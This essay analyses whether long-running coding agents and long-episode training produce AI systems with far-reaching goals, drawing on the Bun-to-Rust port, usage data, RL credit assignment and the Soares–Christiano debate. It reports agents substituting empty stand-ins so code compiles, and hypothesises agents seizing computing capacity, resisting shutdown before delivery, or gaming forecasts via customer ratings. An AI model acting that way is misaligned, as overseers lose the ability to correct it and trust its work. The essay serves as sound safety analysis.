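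With enough automatic checking, a buyer can hand over a whole project to an agent. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes porting Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to another, Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and one engineer supervising Claude finished the port in 11 days. That is nearly 49,000 lines of the original a day, which would take more than 13 hours to read at a line a second, so the engineer can't have supervised the work line by line.

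The Bun port was long, but it had a clear end point, a new program that does what the old one did. The programmer Simon Willison set a much vaguer objective for a strategy game, telling Opus 5.5 to "make it a LOT more fun". In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) reports that the model then spent 12 hours overnight trying out new features and rebalancing the game, and that he found the result deeply entertaining. A game can always be more fun, so the run could end only when the model judged the work finished or Willison lost patience. The furniture shop's agent also has an open-ended duty, but it works for only three minutes at a time. Demand for long runs and demand for open-ended objectives can therefore grow separately.

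### How long do agents work unattended?

The best measurements of run length come from the Anthropic study of autonomy, which timed each turn in Claude Code from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell slightly as many new users joined.

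The rise was smooth, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic takes this as a sign that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed, and that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in.

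These figures predate Opus 5.5 and cover only interactive sessions, so they would miss an agent started by a timer at night. Long runs are probably more common now, but people are still closely involved in more recent data from outside the company. *SWE-chat* (2026) collected nearly 18,000 coding-agent sessions from public software projects up to September 2026, with about 230,000 user prompts and 2 million agent actions, or roughly nine actions per prompt. In the Claude Code sessions that the researchers analysed, 46% of users' turns contained a correction, a rejection or a report of failure. Including interruptions raised the figure only to 50%, so users who objected mostly waited until the agent had finished.

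Over the same months, the share of sessions in which agents wrote at least 99% of the final code rose from 18% in February to 53% in early September. Agents can evidently write almost all of the code without working unsupervised for long.

Counting sessions can hide how much work happens in long runs. The table shows an invented set of 1,000 runs. In one version, a single agent does the ten-hour run. In the other, ten agents work on it in parallel for the full ten hours.

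| Length of run | Number of runs | Share of runs | Share of agent time, one agent | Share of agent time, ten agents on the longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 990 | 99% | 53% | 14% |
| 30 minutes | 9 | 0.9% | 15% | 4% |
| 10 hours | 1 | 0.1% | 32% | 83% |

The median run lasts one minute in both versions, and a survey of typical use would show almost only quick requests. But the single overnight run takes up a third of all agent time, or more than four-fifths if it involves ten agents.

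Agents often wait for other software, though, so the length of a run doesn't measure its computation. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, the developer Juraj Blahunka (2026) timed a 14.6-hour night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features for a phone app. He found that the model was working for only 26% of that time. The agents built the features one at a time. A separate agent started each one, and a manager agent approved the plans and merged the results. On average, each feature took 80 minutes, including about 21 minutes of work by the model. If the same 26% applied to the ten-hour run with one agent in the table, and the shorter runs involved no waiting, the ten-hour run's share of computation would fall from 32% to 11%. Blahunka's night also shows that a long unattended stretch can consist of 11 short jobs, much as an always-on product consists of short runs.

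### How quickly is use spreading?

Agents at AI companies now work more hours than people do. Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation had worked fewer total hours than its staff. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for each human workday. Those 25 or so hours could come from one agent running for a day or from a thousand jobs of a minute and a half each. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues found a 6-to-1 ratio of agent hours to human hours in August, counting the hours of interactive agents.

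A small group of heavy users accounts for much of this use. At customer prices, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, while the top tenth each used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November. The value of researchers' use has recently doubled about every month, according to Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

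In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's equivalent of Claude Code. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and grew fastest among people who were not software developers. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose almost tenfold. This increase is the most direct evidence that customers want longer tasks, but the measure counts requests whether or not the agent succeeded. It also counts a user who made one long request the same as a user who made many.

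Many office workers still use AI very little. According to Rijo, Anthropic's filing shows that people at large companies who use Claude for work other than coding account for less than $75 a month each on average. The median OpenAI researcher uses roughly 170 times as much, assuming 21 working days a month. The comparison is rough because it mixes two companies' figures and OpenAI's staff do not pay the list price, but it shows how much less ordinary customers use AI than the most enthusiastic users do.

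Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer one explanation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. However good the model is, a company that wants agents to work unattended must decide what they may access or change and who is responsible for their mistakes. The rapid change at OpenAI is consistent with this view because OpenAI has two advantages that an insurer or a hospital lacks: its researchers work on software, where mistakes are comparatively easy to catch, and it makes the product itself.

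Slow adoption among ordinary customers would delay demand for long runs, but developers could still train models for them. Usage-based sales brought in 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Franzen, so a customer who leaves a team of agents working overnight brings in far more than one who asks a few questions. By the end of September, more than 1,900 customers had each brought in at least $1 million over the previous year. Anthropic therefore has good reason to train its models for the work its heaviest users want, even if a typical turn in Claude Code still lasts less than a minute.

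## Does training for long tasks reward long-run consequences?

Training for long tasks rewards later consequences, but usually only those that appear before developers score the attempt. Developers typically let the model work through a whole task, score the result once, and use that score to adjust the model's behaviour at every step. An action in the first minute can therefore gain or lose credit for what it causes hours later, but not for anything it causes after the scoring. The few public figures suggest that scoring happens within hours of the start, or within about a week at most.

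### How does a score at the end affect the first step?

Companies train agents in artificial workplaces. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers, give the example of a copy of a spreadsheet program in which the model must build a pivot table. A grader, such as an automatic test or another language model with a list of criteria, then scores the result. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the coding company Cursor rewards its Composer 2 model after each attempt for code that is correct, concise and well engineered.

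Reinforcement learning connects an action to later rewards through a quantity called the return:

*G*ₜ = Σ *γ*ᵏ *r*ₜ₊ₖ, summed from *k* = 0 to the end of the episode.

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The sum has the same form as the one for the agent deciding whether to seize computing capacity, but *γ* is chosen by developers rather than describing the agent's own values. It sets how much credit an action gets for later rewards.

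Policy-gradient methods, the usual way of training language-model agents, then adjust the model for each step in proportion to

*G*ₜ × ∇ log *π*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ).

The term *π*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the probability that the model takes action *a*ₜ in situation *s*ₜ, and ∇ log *π* is the direction in which to adjust the model to make that action more likely. The return sets the size of the adjustment, so training strengthens each action in proportion to the outcome credited to it.

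Suppose an agent takes 600 steps and then gets a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, with no earlier rewards. The first step comes 599 steps before the score, so the return from that step is *γ*⁵⁹⁹ if the agent passes.

| Discount factor | Credit for step 1 | Credit for step 300 | Credit for step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.999 | 55% | 74% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 0.2% | 5% | 100% |

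With a discount factor of 0.99, training would hardly encourage a good first step, even if the whole job depended on it. Several recent methods for long tasks don't discount. In the standard set-up that *Self-Credit* (2026) describes, each attempt gets one pass-or-fail reward, and every step in it gets the same credit. The method, GRPO, has the model attempt a task several times and compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so in the simplest version every step of a passing attempt gets a credit of +0.75 and every step of a failing one gets −0.25.

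The full credit this method gives each action can be inaccurate. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failed attempt may contain many useful actions, which the method discourages as strongly as the mistake that ruined the attempt. These errors average out eventually, but that can take many attempts. If a sensible first step raises the chance of passing from 20% to 30%, developers need about 150 attempts with that step and 150 without it before the difference in pass rates is twice its standard error.

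Each of those attempts takes a lot of computation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* roughly estimates that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, produced about a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour and a half. When an attempt is graded only as a pass or fail, developers learn very little per token. They learn nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that models pass at least 2–3% of the time. Even at 2%, there is a 27% chance that 64 attempts will all fail, which would waste 768 hours of agent time if each attempt takes 12 hours.

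### When does an episode end?

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, defines an episode as one complete attempt at a task. Carlsmith calls this kind of unit an intuitive episode, meaning a stretch of behaviour that seems natural to people, such as a game of chess, and that they reward at the end. The incentivized episode is the period over which training actually penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. Here, "episode" on its own means the incentivized episode. It can't be longer than the training itself, so a model trained from January to July has an episode of at most six months.

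Carlsmith illustrates the difference with an agent that makes one choice a day. It can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Whatever yesterday's agent did, today's agent earns one more point by being selfish. But agents that were always generous would earn 10 points a day, while agents that were always selfish would earn only 1.

Generosity leads to more reward overall, but basic policy-gradient methods don't favour it, because they compare the actions available on a given day and give no credit for whatever made that day good. In a 2020 experiment by Krueger and colleagues, simple agents trained this way learned to be selfish. Their incentivized episode was one day, as people would assume.

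Some agents trained with another method, Q-learning, were generous almost 90% of the time. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action. A usually generous agent makes most of its generous choices on days that follow another generous choice, when it collects the extra 10 points. Generosity therefore appears to earn a high reward, even though the method ignores later days' rewards. The incentivized episode was longer than a day for these agents. Carlsmith is tentative about the details and recommends examining each training process and running experiments on it.

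Cursor's training of its coding model, Composer, is a simpler case. A long coding job can overflow the model's context window. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, describe how Composer stops at a set length, writes a summary of its work and continues from that summary. On one hard problem, an early version worked for 170 turns and condensed more than 100,000 tokens into about 1,000. Cursor applies the final reward to everything the model wrote along the way, including the summaries. If a summary leaves out something the model later needs and the job fails, training makes summaries like it less likely. The episode is therefore the whole job, however many windows it takes, and training gives the model a reason to help with later windows.

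Persistent memory makes it harder to tell where an episode ends. If an agent writes a note during one task and uses it in the next, a developer could credit the note with the second task's success, and the episode would then cover both tasks. If the developer instead scores each task separately and credits only the actions within it, writing the note only makes the first task take longer.

### Training an agent to reproduce research papers

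*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed public account of training for very long tasks. The team trained an open 106-billion-parameter model to reproduce machine-learning research. The agent reads a paper, then writes and runs code for the paper's experiments. Another language model grades the code against a list of criteria. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, which the team considered too long for reinforcement learning on complete attempts.

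Liu and colleagues began by training KLong to imitate Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Software collected papers from three leading conferences and wrote grading criteria for each paper, and Claude made thousands of attempts to reproduce the papers. The researchers blocked the papers' official code to prevent cheating, kept only the better attempts, and trained KLong to predict the actions in them. Since the attempts were too long for the context window, the researchers cut them into overlapping pieces and put the task description and the paper at the start of each piece.

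Imitation training makes KLong more likely to take the recorded action at each step, whatever would have happened next, so it doesn't reward KLong for anything its own actions cause. Later results affect training only because Liu and colleagues used them to choose which recordings to keep.

Reinforcement learning came next, with a limit of two hours per attempt, later raised to four and then six. When time ran out, the software stopped the agent and the grader scored its code. The table gives average scores out of 100 on PaperBench, a test of reproducing 20 papers.

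| Stage of training | Score | Gain over the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| General training only | 38.6 | – |
| Imitation of long attempts | 55.9 | 17.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, two-hour limit | 57.3 | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, four-hour limit | 58.7 | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, six-hour limit | 62.6 | 3.9 |

Imitation produced about 72% of the total gain and, before the timed reinforcement learning began, lengthened the average attempt from 1.5 to 8.9 hours and from 115 to 733 turns. KLong therefore learned to work for almost nine hours without being rewarded for what its own actions led to nine hours later. This weakens the argument that demand for long-running agents will produce far-sighted ones, because developers can meet some of that demand without long reinforcement learning episodes.

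Liu and colleagues think the longer time limits helped the agent deal with delayed rewards. They may be right, but the model had also trained more by the six-hour stage, so the scores aren't enough to separate the two explanations. The true episode may also have been shorter than six hours. Liu and colleagues again cut each attempt into pieces, and their formula gives each piece its own reward. The formula allows that reward to be either the score of the code as it stood at the end of the piece or the score of the final code. In the first case, an early action got no credit for what it made possible in later pieces. In the second, the episode lasted for the whole attempt.

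KLong's final score was well above the 51.3 of Kimi K2 Thinking, a much larger open model, but below the 69.8 of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which it had imitated. The benefits of the reinforcement learning are less certain on other kinds of work, where the gains could easily be due to chance. With this training, KLong solved 314 of 500 software problems instead of 304, 8 of 48 hard command-line tasks instead of 7, and 23 of 300 security tasks instead of 15.

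### Other ways to train for long tasks

Much of the research that Chen and colleagues surveyed tries to give models more feedback than a single score at the end. They counted 130 papers on reinforcement learning for long tasks, many of them about dividing credit for the final result, and 37 on supervising the steps themselves. These approaches can affect episode length differently.

Some methods divide the final score more precisely, for instance by assigning credit to segments of an attempt instead of treating all its steps alike. This wastes fewer training attempts but doesn't shorten the episode, because an early step still gains or loses credit according to how the job turns out.

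Other methods evaluate a step when it happens. *TRCA* (2026) combines a pass-or-fail result for the whole task with scores for individual steps against written criteria. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 partly with feedback that adjusted the model's behaviour on a single turn of a long attempt, on matters such as coding style and communication. This kind of feedback doesn't depend on what the turn leads to, so for that part of the training the episode is very short. A model can still learn habits this way that are good for a long project.

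Judging steps well is difficult. According to Chen and colleagues, one well-known project on mathematical reasoning needed 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. Language models can judge steps more cheaply, but a model trained to do this may reward steps that look plausible over steps that are correct.

Developers can also train on short problems and rely on the skills to carry over to longer ones. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, trained models to reason over longer problems using only existing data from short ones. In *Reasoning Cache*, models alternate between reasoning and summarising, and keep improving their answers at about ten times the length used in training. Both papers study reasoning, which is easier to extend than a project involving customers and colleagues.

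Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks with a better scaffold, and always-on agents already depend on timers and stored notes to keep working for months. If developers rely on a scaffold for very long objectives, as Carlsmith suggests they might, they would never need to train the models inside it on whether the agent achieved its user's long-term goal.

### How long are episodes in practice?

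Agents usually work faster than people, so a task that takes a person a week doesn't need a week-long episode. METR says agents take fewer actions, often write code in one go and have less to look up. It doesn't publish exact times because they vary with the agent's set-up and the company running the model.

How much time a faster agent saves depends on how much of the job is waiting. Suppose a project takes a person 40 hours, with 30 hours of thinking and typing and 10 hours of waiting for experiments. An agent that thinks and types ten times as fast would finish in 13 hours, because the first part would take 3 hours but the experiments would still take 10. Making the agent a hundred times as fast would save less than 3 hours more. Training the ten-times-faster agent on this project would reward it for consequences up to 13 hours away, even though the project's task horizon would be listed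 as a working week.

Simulation can compress time much further. A developer could build a simulated shop in which a year of trading takes four hours, and reward the agent for its profit at the end. Training would then favour actions that pay off late in the simulated year. Carlsmith notes that a model may measure time in simulated steps or in tokens, and that it is unclear how these would translate into calendar time in the real world. Clock time may therefore understate how far ahead such training teaches a model to plan.

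There appears to be no published figure for the length of training episodes at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Rohin Shah, head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, came closest to giving one in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, though he was not speaking for the company. He ruled out reinforcement learning on year-long attempts and added that "maybe" it would cover "a week or a month at most". The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarised this as a week at most for now, but Shah's own words were less firm and closer to a prediction than to a report of current practice.

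Smaller developers have published more. KLong's time limit rose to six hours. Cursor also trains Composer on the reactions of real users. It says it gets their feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and expects to wait a few hours or longer as agents take on longer jobs. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected more long tasks in training. One described full jobs spread across several browser tabs and programs, though an agent might still finish such a job in less than an hour.

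### What if the results take a year?

Longer episodes slow down learning. A developer has to see how one round of attempts turned out before improving the model and starting the next. In 90 days, a developer can run 360 consecutive six-hour rounds, 12 week-long rounds, or three month-long rounds, but can't finish a year-long one. Running thousands of attempts at once provides more data for each round but doesn't shorten it. Developers can overlap rounds, but then they are adjusting the current model using attempts by an older version.

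Developers who want an agent to pursue results a year away can score its early behaviour using a forecast of those results. Suppose an agent handles complaints for a subscription business, and each training attempt lasts a week. Refusing most refunds brings in £5,000 of profit that week, and granting them brings in £3,000. If the reward is the week's profit, training favours refusing. But the company's analysts expect refusals to cost £10,000 in cancelled subscriptions over the following year. If the developers subtract that forecast loss from the reward, refusing scores −£5,000 and granting refunds still scores £3,000, so training favours granting them.

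The episode is still one week, because the reward is the same whether or not the customers leave. If the analysts are wrong, the training doesn't correct the mistake. The agent might also learn to improve the forecast without making customers any more likely to stay, for example by persuading unhappy customers to give high ratings.

Carlsmith compares this arrangement to a performance review. If a supervisor is good at predicting long-term profit and hard to fool, an employee may do best by working towards that profit without thinking about the supervisor. But forecasts miss things that a year of real results would reveal. A reviewer might correctly expect a plan to make money without noticing that it would harm people outside the company, and training would then reward the plan.

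Judging by expected results also means that the length of an episode no longer limits how far ahead a model can be rewarded for planning. A company can't train a model on hundreds of ten-year attempts, but it can ask a grader every day which of two plans will leave the business stronger in ten years. The cheapest way to train for long-run objectives could therefore reward planning far beyond the end of any episode.

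## Does finishing long tasks require wanting long-run outcomes?

To finish a long task, an agent has to keep working towards one result despite obstacles. In that sense it must want the result, but it need not want anything that comes after the task. This matters because if only far-sighted systems could do long tasks, demand for that work would select for them however developers set the rewards.

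Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that the ability to do long tasks develops together with wanting things. He was answering people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much and who asked when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. He replied that the models of 2023 were also bad at long tasks, such as novel engineering projects or writing a book series with lots of foreshadowing, and that not wanting much and being bad at long tasks were more or less the same fact.

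### Soares's argument

The argument starts from how often unexpected events disrupt plans. If a project brings 20 surprises and each can turn out three ways, a plan that covered every case would need about 3.5 billion branches (3²⁰). In an earlier comment quoted in the discussion, Soares gave the example of biological experiments, where each result determines the next experiment and may force the scientist to rethink the subject. Keeping a reasoner on the job to respond to results as they come in takes far less work than planning for every case.

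That reasoner has to return to the same target after every setback. If it switched targets at each obstacle, it would rarely reach the one it started with. Soares therefore expects a system that is good at long tasks to be good at removing obstacles in general, while continuing to steer towards a particular outcome.

Soares uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, whatever is happening inside it. Soares adapts an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if the blender removed oranges someone had put in it, fetched apples from the pantry and plugged itself in, people might start to talk about its goals. Such wanting comes in degrees. A chess program has some of it, because it steers the board towards checkmate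 however its opponent plays. Soares concludes that an AI that became good at long tasks without coming to want more would be a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise.

Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that the system need not want what its developers trained it to achieve. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Pursuing these tended to spread their genes, so aliens watching them might have concluded that they wanted to pass on as many genes as possible, but humans later invented birth control. An AI might similarly pursue a mix of things that went along with success in training. If its developers then tried to shut it down, they would be another obstacle, and the system would be very good at getting round obstacles.

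In a December 2024 review of the post, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out that none of this makes disaster inevitable. An AI can want both to finish a long job and to act with integrity, and the second desire can outweigh the first when they conflict. Thorstad's example of the unrobbed bank illustrates the same point. Byrnes did endorse the post's central observation. Investors who complain that AI can't yet found and run a company have noticed the same thing as safety researchers who are relieved that AI doesn't push hard towards goals of its own, so a developer who satisfies those investors also removes the researchers' reason for relief.

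### What did the critics say?

Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, objected that a model can be good at answering "Which action would bring about the most X?" without wanting X. If asked about Y instead, it will find good ways to get Y. Whoever writes the prompt chooses the target, whereas arguments about AI risk depend on wants that people can't control or test for.

Christiano thought Soares was relying on two senses of "want". In the weaker sense, any system that completes a long task wanted to complete it, by definition. In the stronger sense, a system that wants something will undermine tests and safety measures that stand in its way. Language-model agents in 2023 already suggested ways around obstacles when asked, so they wanted things in the weaker sense, but this was no evidence that they wanted things in the stronger sense.

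Christiano did expect more capable systems to want things. He thought a system that earns high reward in many different situations was particularly likely to want the reward, or something that reliably accompanies it. But he linked this to general competence, not to long tasks in particular. If he is right, demand for long-running agents would change models' goals mainly by making models more capable, and demand for better chatbots could do the same.

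Another participant pointed out that a person can come up with plans for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it, and thought other systems probably could too. A defender of Soares replied that this changed the question, because Soares accepts that a system can achieve X without wanting X and doubts only that it could do so without wanting anything at all. On this view, an AI that could answer sufficiently hard and varied questions would probably have goals too, and answering questions would probably not be the main one.

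Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research asked which part of a system has to want the long-run outcome. People can ask a model for a good next action, carry it out, and ask again when something unexpected happens. The whole system may then reach a long-run outcome even if the model wants only to give a good answer. Companies can work like this, with a manager who cares about next year redirecting an employee who cares about today. Another participant objected that people throughout a company want things, since employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs. Greenblatt agreed, but saw no clear need for those wants to be long-run, and thought that a want's time horizon matters a lot for how dangerous it is.

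Dividing up the work may move the danger from the model to the system around it. Another commenter suggested that the model might look harmless when examined alone, but that the model and the software that keeps prompting it might together pursue an objective very effectively. People have a reason to let the whole system act more freely on harder problems. Myopic goals could therefore remain common among models while long-range objectives spread among the systems people build from them. Greenblatt's reassurance was that people design the part that keeps such a system on course, so they can understand and change it.

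Alex Turner, first author of the power-seeking theorems, expected AI to manage long tasks, such as writing novels with foreshadowing, without general goals that persist from one situation to the next. He expected most of an agent's drive to come from a scaffold that prompts the model to plan, criticise its work, carry on and summarise. Christiano also found foreshadowing a weak example, because a writer can choose an event, note it down and add hints along the way.

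Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, replied that an AI whose wants can be controlled still wants things. He thought a well-prompted model in a scaffold already wanted things to some degree. An AI that wanted only what its prompt told it to want would be "super safe", but would not be a counterexample to Soares's claim. Kokotajlo proposed settling whether AIs that can do long tasks also want things before arguing about whether people will be able to see and control those wants. He hoped people would be able to, if models' written reasoning stayed a faithful record of their thinking, but conceded that this was doubtful under heavy reinforcement learning.

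Kokotajlo's reply defends Soares's title but somewhat weakens the argument, because the danger then depends entirely on the later question about control. If the prompt sets what an agent wants, it also sets how far into the future the agent's goals extend. A customer who asks for the highest profit over ten years gives the agent a ten-year objective, and can replace it the next morning with a request to tidy a spreadsheet.

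### What a large migration requires

The port of Bun to Rust is a good test because it was long and was clearly delivered on 14 May, when the new code replaced the old in the project's main branch. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimated that the job would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used, so he has some interest in reporting success, but he describes the failures in detail.

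Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows over the 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. In a typical loop, one copy wrote code, two reviewed it and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to look for faults.

The table lists the main things the project had to track, recover from and protect. The last column is about an agent that wants a successful delivery and does not care what happens afterwards.

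| Requirement | What happened | Would the delivery-only agent have a reason to do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Track decisions | Agents shared a guide to translating Zig into Rust and a table of how long each piece of data must stay in memory | Yes, because later steps depended on both |
| Track unfinished work | Agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, then a list of failing test files that fell from 972 to 23 in two days | Yes, because delivery required finishing both lists |
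| Recover from collisions | Agents disrupted one another's work with version-control commands, until new instructions banned those commands | Yes, because lost work delays delivery |
| Recover from shortcuts | Agents replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins, until a new rule stopped them | Yes, if the tests would expose the stand-ins |
| Protect the tests | Agents skipped and deleted none, and Sumner checked that the tests were really running | Yes, if someone checks; otherwise deleting a test might help it |
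| Keep the code maintainable | Agents stayed close to the structure of the original | Only if the instructions or the reviewers require it |

Only maintainability concerns the period after delivery, and it was Sumner who thought ahead about it. He wondered how his team would maintain the new code, and decided to have the agents make it look like a direct translation of the old code. Each agent only had to match the file in front of it, and a reviewer could check the match immediately. A short-sighted agent could follow this instruction, even though Sumner chose it out of concern for the following years.

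Both sides could cite the empty functions. The agents' task was to get every part of the program to compile, and they did so without making the parts work. That fits Soares's warning that a system may aim at something close to what people intended, although the mistake here was about an instruction and not necessarily a goal from training. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem was gone a few hours later. Christiano had described this kind of redirection by prompt.

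Much of the persistence came from outside the models. Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the workflows, reading their output and having Claude rewrite the loops when something went wrong. Sumner, the loops and the test suite together kept the project working toward its goal, much like Greenblatt's company.

An agent doesn't always need a person to keep it on course through a long coding task. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* quotes an April 2026 Epoch AI report that found Claude Opus 4.6 had autonomously rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job Epoch believed would take an engineer weeks. However, this task too had a definite end.

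The port introduced 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did, and Sumner's team has fixed them all. In one case, the agents wrote a placeholder number with a comment about replacing it in a later phase, but it was still there in the finished port. It cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit that limit even though every test had passed.

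An agent that cared about Bun's users would have had a reason to go back to that number. But such an agent could also have forgotten to, so the mistake is weak evidence about what the agents wanted. It does show what customers might gain from an agent that considers what happens after delivery. Customers can get some of the same benefit from more checking. After the merge, Sumner's team completed 11 rounds of security review and set up round-the-clock automated testing of the parts of Bun that read code and data files.

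### Which predictions can now be judged?

Soares's central prediction has come true in its weaker sense. Faisal reports that, in METR's latest results, models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and agents on projects like Bun keep working through thousands of errors towards a result. But Soares's definition almost guarantees this, since a system that often gave up or drifted off task would not finish. If long tasks also required goals that people can't redirect, today's agents should already have them. The agents on the Bun port changed course when Sumner edited a prompt, which is mild evidence that long tasks don't require such goals. Telling the agents to abandon the job would have been a better test, because the new instructions helped them finish it.

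Turner made the most precise forecast. He gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI could write novels that won at least half of their comparisons with novels picked at random from a typical American bookshop. The judges would be blinded human readers, or models that largely agreed with human readers. If AI could do this, he was 85% confident that models as tool-like as GPT-4 could too, which puts the whole prediction at about 60%. The deadline has passed, but progress in coding doesn't show whether AI can write novels that good. There was also never an agreed test for whether a model was tool-like. Turner suggested asking a sample of AI researchers how much a system seemed to want things, while another participant thought the field was still many scientific insights away from defining the difference between a tool and an agent.

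He expected scaffolds to supply most of the drive, which looks partly right. Bun's loops gave each agent its next task, and always-on products rely on timers and stored notes. But KLong learned to keep working for hours longer by imitating another model, so training can also make the model itself much more persistent.

Greenblatt's reassurance has become less secure since 2023. He said it would no longer hold if agents got most of their power from a great deal of reinforcement learning, rather than from imitating people or following a process that people had designed. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, and coding is where long-running agents are most common. It is unclear how much of these agents' ability comes from reinforcement learning, and in KLong's case imitation contributed more.

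Two other forecasts remain untested. In another comment quoted in the discussion, Soares doubted that the multimodal models then about to appear, if trained only on data up to 1990, could come up with certain later ideas about what superintelligent machines should do, such as working out what humanity would want if it knew more. Testing this would require specially training a model, and it would be more a test of original thinking than of wanting. Christiano suspected that Soares would still be writing such posts after AI had made research and development ten times faster. In the METR study of Anthropic that Newsroom America mentions, the estimated speed-up in AI progress at the company was about twofold.

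Christiano had also asked Soares to name a task that AI could not do before it became "want-y". Without an answer, Soares's supporters can interpret each new success as a sign that the agents now want more, while his critics can interpret it as a sign that the task never required wanting.

### How far ahead must the wanting reach?

Soares's argument does show that, at a minimum, something in the system must keep aiming at delivery until it happens. If one agent does the whole port, its goal must concern an outcome 11 days away at the start and one day away on the tenth day. If a scaffold divides the port into hour-long jobs, no agent needs a goal that extends more than an hour ahead, but the scaffold or the engineer must still direct those jobs toward the final result.

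Even an agent whose goal stops at delivery has some reason to resist control before then. Shutting it down on day 3 would prevent the delivery it wants, but by day 12, after delivery, it would have no such reason to resist. A longer job makes this motive last longer and leaves more time in which gaining power could help the agent deliver.

In the earlier example, computing capacity takes an agent 10 units to seize and yields 1 unit a day from the thirtieth day after the seizure. If the agent counts every day up to delivery equally and ignores everything later, the capacity is worthless to it on an 11-day job, but on a 180-day job seizing it is worthwhile until about day 140. The agent cares only about finishing the current task in both cases, but a goal that extends six months ahead is hardly myopic. Longer tasks could therefore make myopic goals rarer even if no model ever cares about what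 happens after delivery, provided that a single agent holds the goal for the whole job.

There is no corresponding maximum, since an agent that wants people to be using Bun in ten years would be just as persistent. Persistence also doesn't make a goal unlimited, because even a very persistent agent can have nothing left to do once the port is finished.

One commenter compared many human wants to an apple-pie business in a healthy economy. The business forms when pies are profitable and dissolves when they aren't, without trying to last forever. Someone else replied that its owners probably want money and status, and that those wants last much longer than the business. An agent's drive to finish a migration could likewise disappear at delivery, or it could serve a goal that continues afterwards. The two kinds of agent could behave identically during the 11 days of work, so success at the task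 doesn't reveal which one developers have trained. Which kind they are more likely to get depends on what training does to a model's goals.

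## Could training lead a model to care about what happens after the episode?

Training could produce a model that cares about what happens after the episode, even though nothing that happens then can affect its reward. The most detailed analysis is still Carlsmith's 2023 report, which concludes that training for long-term work makes such goals more likely, though several steps in its argument rest on intuition. There appear to be no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that vary episode length and measure how far ahead the resulting models' goals extend.

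### What can training reward?

Suppose developers train a model on maths problems and score each attempt after five minutes. The score can't depend on whether anyone solves the problem in the next century, so training puts no direct pressure on the model to care about that. If the model cares anyway, it may lose reward. In Carlsmith's example, the model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem one day, because it calculates that the letter will do more to make an eventual solution likely than working on the problem would. The model fails the task, so training makes such letters rarer.

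A model trained on month-long episodes likewise loses reward if it sacrifices this month's results for next year's. Carlsmith calls this the most basic argument against expecting beyond-episode goals, and thinks it applies equally to five-minute and month-long episodes.

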